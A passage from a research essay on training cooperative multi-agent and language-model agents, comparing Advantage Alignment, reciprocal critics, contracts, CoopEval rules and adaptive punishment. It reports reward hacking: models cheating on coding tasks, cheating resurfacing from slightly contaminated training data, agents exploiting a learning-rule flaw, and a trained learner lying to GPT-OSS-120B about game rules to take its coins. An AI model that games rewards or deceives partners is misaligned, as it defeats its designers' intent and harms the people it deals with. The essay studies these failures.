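Telling the model in the prompt that it may cheat is not a dependable remedy either. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from this permission in the models they tested. Even when the permission helps, the model still cheats on the task. Fixing the reward prevents the cheating, so it is the better solution when the designer can find the flaw.

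A model may also have learned to cheat in earlier training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) used tasks that separately checked whether a model passed the tests and whether its answer was mathematically correct. When just 1% of the supervised training examples contained reward hacking, the behaviour resurfaced during later reinforcement learning, which also spread it beyond the original kind of task. A designer who trains a model on sample negotiations before adding a social reward should therefore check the samples for players who gain approval by deceiving others.

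None of these reward-hacking experiments used a social reward, but they make it plausible that a flawed social term could have similar effects. This could happen if exploiting the term involves behavior the model already associates with bad character, such as lying to a partner to get a higher approval rating. Earning less to reach an SVO target might not have the same effects, because it doesn't resemble dishonesty.

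A designer could test this in a negotiation game with three groups of models. The first group would earn a bonus for the partner's reported satisfaction, which a model could raise by lying about the deal. The second would earn the bonus only for what the partner actually gained. The third would have the same flawed bonus as the first, but its prompt would explain that bluffing is part of the game. The designer would then test all three groups for deception and sabotage in unrelated tasks. If only the first group got worse, the result would extend the coding findings to a social reward. If the first and third groups got worse by the same amount, the permission in the prompt would not have limited the harm.

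## Getting cooperation without a social term

A designer can keep each agent's own extrinsic reward and change how the agent learns, or change the rules of the game so that agents earn more reward by cooperating. Some methods that researchers present as working without a social term also change the training reward, so the designer should check what each method adds to the agent's updates and payoffs.

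### Learning how a partner will respond

LIO agents anticipate what a partner will learn from the rewards they give it. Opponent-aware learning, also called opponent shaping, extends this to all of an agent's actions. The agent still maximises its own return, but accounts for how its behaviour changes its partner's.

The best-known early method, LOLA (2018), calculates the update that a simple learner would make, then adjusts the agent's policy so that the partner's next policy serves the agent better. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a cheaper way to get a similar effect. They assume that the partner learns to maximise its own return, and that it chooses an action more often the more return it expects from it. For an agent 1 with a partner 2, the argument runs as follows:

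1. Agent 1's return depends on what the partner does. The partner's choices depend on the returns it expects, and those depend on how agent 1 will behave later.
2. If something the partner did turned out well for agent 1, agent 1 gains by making that action more attractive. It can do this by acting in ways that benefit the partner afterwards.
3. If the partner's action turned out badly for agent 1, agent 1 gains by acting in ways that hurt the partner afterwards.

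The algorithm measures "well" and "badly" by the advantage, which is how much better things went than the agent's critic expected. An ordinary actor-critic method uses only the agent's own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses

A₁(t) + βγ × [γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …] × A₂(t)

The bracket adds up agent 1's past advantages, A₂(t) is the partner's present advantage, and β sets the strength of the added part.

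Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +3 for its partner. If agent 1's only earlier advantage was 2, from one step ago, the bracketed term is 1.8 and the sum is −1 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 3 = 3.86, so training makes cooperating more likely. If that earlier advantage was −2 instead, the sum is −5.86, and training makes cooperating less likely. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Duque and colleagues' agents learned a strategy close to copying the partner's last move.

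The added part resembles a social term whose weight changes with the agent's recent experience and can become negative. But Duque and colleagues derive it from the agent's own return and prove that it has no effect on agents already at a Nash equilibrium. As with potential-based shaping, this preserves mutual defection as much as mutual cooperation. A one-shot game has no past advantages, so the added part is zero and the agent learns to defect as usual. The method therefore helps agents find cooperation that repeated play can already sustain.

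Duque and colleagues also tested the method in a seven-player version of Harvest, where five copies of the trained agent shared the apples with two exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent trained to exploit others scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and the best baseline scored 0.94. Agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards scored 0.39. Duque and colleagues reported the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

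Larger groups raise a problem that the two-player argument does not cover. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for several agents, which multiplies the same bracket by each other agent's advantage in turn. The bracket measures how well things have gone for the agent but not who was responsible, so after one of six partners exploits the agent, the formula favours actions that hurt all six.

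### Language models that drift towards greed

Language models often cooperate before any training on games, so they might not need such a method. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this with small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of one of three games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the prompt calls the moves A and B.
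- **Split.** Each agent says how many hats, books and balls it wants. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to an agent, and both can see all the values. If they ask for too much, they share the items in proportion to their requests.
- **Trust-and-Split.** The agents divide ten coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. They exchange messages before making their requests, so an agent can lie about its hand.

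All the models became greedy in all three games when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on their own rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, their rewards started above the payoff for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, using eight runs per game. The table gives average rewards per round, with the partner's in brackets. The cooperators in Split follow a fixed rule, while those in Trust-and-Split learned from the sum of both agents' rewards.

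| Pair | Split | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 82.5 (82.5) | 27.5 (27.5) |
| Cooperator with greedy | 68.3 (141.7) | 17.5 (50.6) |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 82.0 (86.5) | 26.2 (30.0) |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperator | 134 (102.7) | 44.9 (37.1) |

The trained agents did well together and lost little to greedy partners. After a partner made a greedy request, they typically retaliated, then cooperated again once the partner did. But they also took advantage of partners that always cooperated. A method based on the agent's own return should produce this behavior, since the agent has no reason to cooperate with a partner that never retaliates.

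Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended at the greedy payoff, so given the overall average, the other six must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. Cooperators trained on the summed reward earned 49.9 with one another, so training with the social term worked better as long as no greedy agent was present.

In a harder test, Piche and colleagues froze one agent and trained another to earn as much as possible when playing against it. Against GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort, the learner learned to claim that scissors beat rock and then ask for the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and its reward fell as the learner's rose. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the learner did best by cooperating. Telling an untrained model to play tit for tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

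The method is still fragile. All three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B, ended up producing malformed text, though Piche and colleagues had not tuned the settings for it. The strength β also needs tuning, because agents become greedy if it is too low. If it is too high, they can increase the added part by making their own advantages negative, since the product of two negative advantages is positive. Agents can therefore exploit a flaw in the learning rule much as they would exploit one in a social term.

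### Estimating what the partner gains

Advantage Alignment needs the partner's advantages during training, and therefore the partner's rewards. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, replace these advantages with an estimate. Their agent learns to predict how the partner will respond to each of its actions. It then estimates what the partner stands to gain by applying its own critic with the roles swapped, and adds α times this estimate to its own expected return.

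The policy now maximises its own return plus a weighted estimate of the partner's, which is also the aim of the simplest social term, although Morri and colleagues describe this as leaving the rewards alone. Like that term, it leaves the agent open to exploitation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the agent earned 0.7 per round against an ordinary learner, which earned 3.7.

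To prevent this, the agent also learns a hostile policy, which subtracts the estimate instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running total of how far the partner's actions fall short of what a cooperative partner would have done. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then cooperates again. With this switch, the agent and the ordinary learner together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two ordinary learners. The result was the same whether the agent had trained beforehand or learned alongside its partner.

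Retaliation was less useful in a small version of Cleanup, where agents must coordinate as well as resist exploitation. The pair earned 16 with the switch, 18 without it and 14 when both were ordinary learners, but results varied too much across the five runs to rank the three setups. The switching agent tried to zap its partner about twice as often as the agent that always cooperated.

The method covers only two players, and the swapped critic makes sense only if both have the same actions and similar interests. It worked when the payoffs differed in size but kept the same order. A partner with entirely different goals would get the wrong kind of help.

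### Contracts

A contract changes the payoffs with the players' consent. Suppose two players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs both agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| A defects | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Any payment above 2 has this effect. A payment between 1 and 2 removes fear, but not greed, as a reason to defect. Both players gain by signing, because without the contract they would get 1 each. The contract doesn't change the total payoff in any cell, and nobody pays when both cooperate.

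Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, extend this to Markov games. One agent proposes a contract, and it takes effect only if all the others accept. After that, the program moves reward between agents according to what they do. They prove that if every agent sees the full state and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible collective return. (A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that also holds from every situation the game could reach, which rules out empty threats.)

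The theorem does not guarantee a fair division. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer could add a fee of 2 for signing, leaving the other player with 3 − 2 = 1, no more than without a contract, while the proposer gets 5. Letting several agents make proposals does not solve this, because the theorem's guarantee then no longer holds. A designer can limit the payments to make the split fairer, but this may reduce the collective return.

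Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with two, four and eight agents in five games, including Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, the other agents gave an agent up to 0.2 reward for each piece of waste it removed. In Harvest, an agent gave up as much as 10 reward for eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby. Ordinary training with contracts worked in simple games but did badly in Cleanup with four or more agents, probably because agents began proposing contracts before they had learned to play under them. The researchers therefore spent nine tenths of training on random contracts, then let agents learn what to propose and accept.

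With this schedule, contracts led to a much higher collective return than selfish learning in almost every setting. In Cleanup, Harvest and a traffic game, they also did at least as well as a single program controlling all the agents, except in Harvest with two agents, where there were enough apples for both. However, the researchers wrote the possible contracts by hand and gave agents the positions of nearby apples and waste instead of images. As with a reputation term, a designer has to know which behavior to reward.

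### Which rules work for language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared contracts with other changes to the rules. Six language models played four social dilemmas in every combination, each with instructions to maximise its own points. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and Tewolde and colleagues did not train them further. They tested four kinds of rule:

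- **Repetition.** The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round.
- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, but players can see what a new partner did before.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator move for them. Its plan is public and depends on who else has delegated.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, the models wrote and voted on the proposals themselves. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column is an estimate of what would happen if users kept moving to whichever models earned more.

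| Rule | Average of the six models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, both cooperation and universal defection can be equilibria under all four rules, so the differences reflect how well these models used each rule. Contracts did well partly because one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. The older GPT-4o did poorly with contracts, averaging 0.45.

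Reputation worked badly. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. A good record therefore benefited an agent very little. Agents trained to use reputations may do better. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents learned to judge others from gossip and direct experience. In groups of ten, they cooperated more than agents trained with LOLA, and removing either source of information reduced cooperation.

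The last column of the CoopEval table is encouraging, because selection for high earnings usually favours defectors. But the selection was only among the same six models, so it does not show what would happen if someone trained a model to exploit a particular rule, as Piche and colleagues' learner did with GPT-OSS-120B.

### Fines that adapt to the offender

Fines can also make defection unprofitable, but in most games the agent that imposes one has to pay for it. Each agent would rather leave the job to others. Envy gave agents in Harvest a reason to do it, at a high cost in fines. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, instead let a formula decide whom each agent fines and how heavily:

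1. Before the main training, each agent trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would reduce its own reward most. The network gives each action a probability, and the agent treats any action with an above-average probability as defection.
2. The agent starts by fining every defection it sees. It then lowers the probability of a fine by the share of past periods in which fines failed to reduce defection. If they failed in three periods out of ten, the probability is 0.7.
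3. The most harmful action gets the full fine, and the others get less in proportion to their probabilities.

The program subtracts from each agent's training reward the fines imposed on it and the cost of fining others. The method therefore changes the reward, and the agents' policies don't determine whether one agent fines another. Every agent's designer must install the formula for this to solve the problem of who will punish. A designer who cared about only one agent would do better to leave the formula out and benefit from the fines other agents impose.

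A public goods game shows how large the fine has to be. Five agents each decide whether to put 1 into a pool, which the program triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own contribution, losing 0.4. If the four others each fine a defector δ, contributing is better when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. In the experiments, a fine of 0.3 always produced full cooperation, but a fine of 0.2 did so only when an agent lost 0.4 or less by fining another. The calculation doesn't capture this effect because it assumes that punishing takes the same amount from an agent whether or not it contributes.

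Tang and colleagues compared the method with LOLA, the influence reward, D3C and several others in four grid games. In each game, it either had the highest collective score or reached a high score fastest. In Coins, D3C also learned to leave the other agent's coins alone, but more slowly. In a foraging game with 12 agents, eating forbidden berries permanently lowered the value of the ordinary ones. Only adaptive punishment stopped the agents that could eat the forbidden berries from doing so.

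These scores leave out the fines and the reward agents lose by imposing them, so they may overstate the gain over methods that use fewer fines. Tang and colleagues also set the fine in each game to cancel the gain from defecting. The adaptive probability made almost no difference when all the agents used the method. In Coins, they scored 24.63 with it and 24.62 when every defection was fined. It helped against partners that always defected, by reducing the reward agents lost by imposing fines.

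The rule for detecting defection has a flaw too. Unless the network gives every action the same probability, at least one action has an above-average probability. The most harmful action then gets the full fine, even if it does almost no harm. In Harvest, that could mean fining an agent for picking an apple that the group could easily spare.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it changes | Information in training | Enforcement | Partners that do not learn |
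|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | The learning rule | Partners' rewards | None | The agent limits its losses but cannot reform them |
| Swapped critic with retaliation | The learning rule and, in effect, the objective | Partner's actions | None | The agent keeps returning to punishment |
| Contracts | The rules of the game | The conduct that the contract names | A system that moves rewards | They must at least be able to accept an offer |
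| Adaptive punishment | The rules and the training reward | Actions of the agents in view | A system that collects fines | The agent gradually stops fining them |

Fewer of these methods now require too much computation to be practical. According to Piche and colleagues, the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Training with Advantage Alignment took no longer than ordinary reinforcement learning, from 6 hours on one H100 processor for the prisoner's dilemma to 48 for Trust-and-Split. Agents that use contracts must learn to play under many different payoffs, so they usually need more training than agents with a single fixed reward.

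Advantage Alignment needs other agents' rewards only during training, and the trained agent acts on what it can observe. Inequity aversion and SVO have the same requirement, so lack of access to those rewards is no reason to choose either of them over Advantage Alignment.

Enforcement is harder to provide outside a simulator. A program can move reward between simulated agents directly, but two companies' negotiating agents would need a payment system and a record of conduct that both accept. If they have these, contracts suit strangers well. The contract games in CoopEval lasted one round, so the players had neither the shared past nor the shared future that methods based on retaliation require.

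### When a social term is the better choice

A social term can work where an agent won't meet its partner again and nobody can enforce an agreement. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an agent trained with Advantage Alignment still defects, while a weight above 2/3 on the other player's payoff makes it cooperate. The drawback for the designer is that the agent will cooperate even with a selfish partner.

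The designer may also care about someone who cannot retaliate, pay or sign a contract. Advantage Alignment agents took more than their share from partners that always cooperated, and a contract between two agents does not protect a bystander they trap in a hallway. An agent that maximises only its own return has no reason to avoid harming them, however well it predicts what they will learn. To protect them, the designer has to include their interests in the agent's reward or in the limits on what it may do.

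A designer can combine the two approaches by giving an agent a social term and making its generosity depend on how the partner behaves. Morri and colleagues' switching agent comes close. A useful test would be to give an Advantage Alignment agent a small weight on its partner's reward in Trust-and-Split, then pair it with both cooperative and greedy partners. The combination would be worth keeping if the cooperators earned more than 37.1 per round and the agent still earned about 26 against greedy partners.
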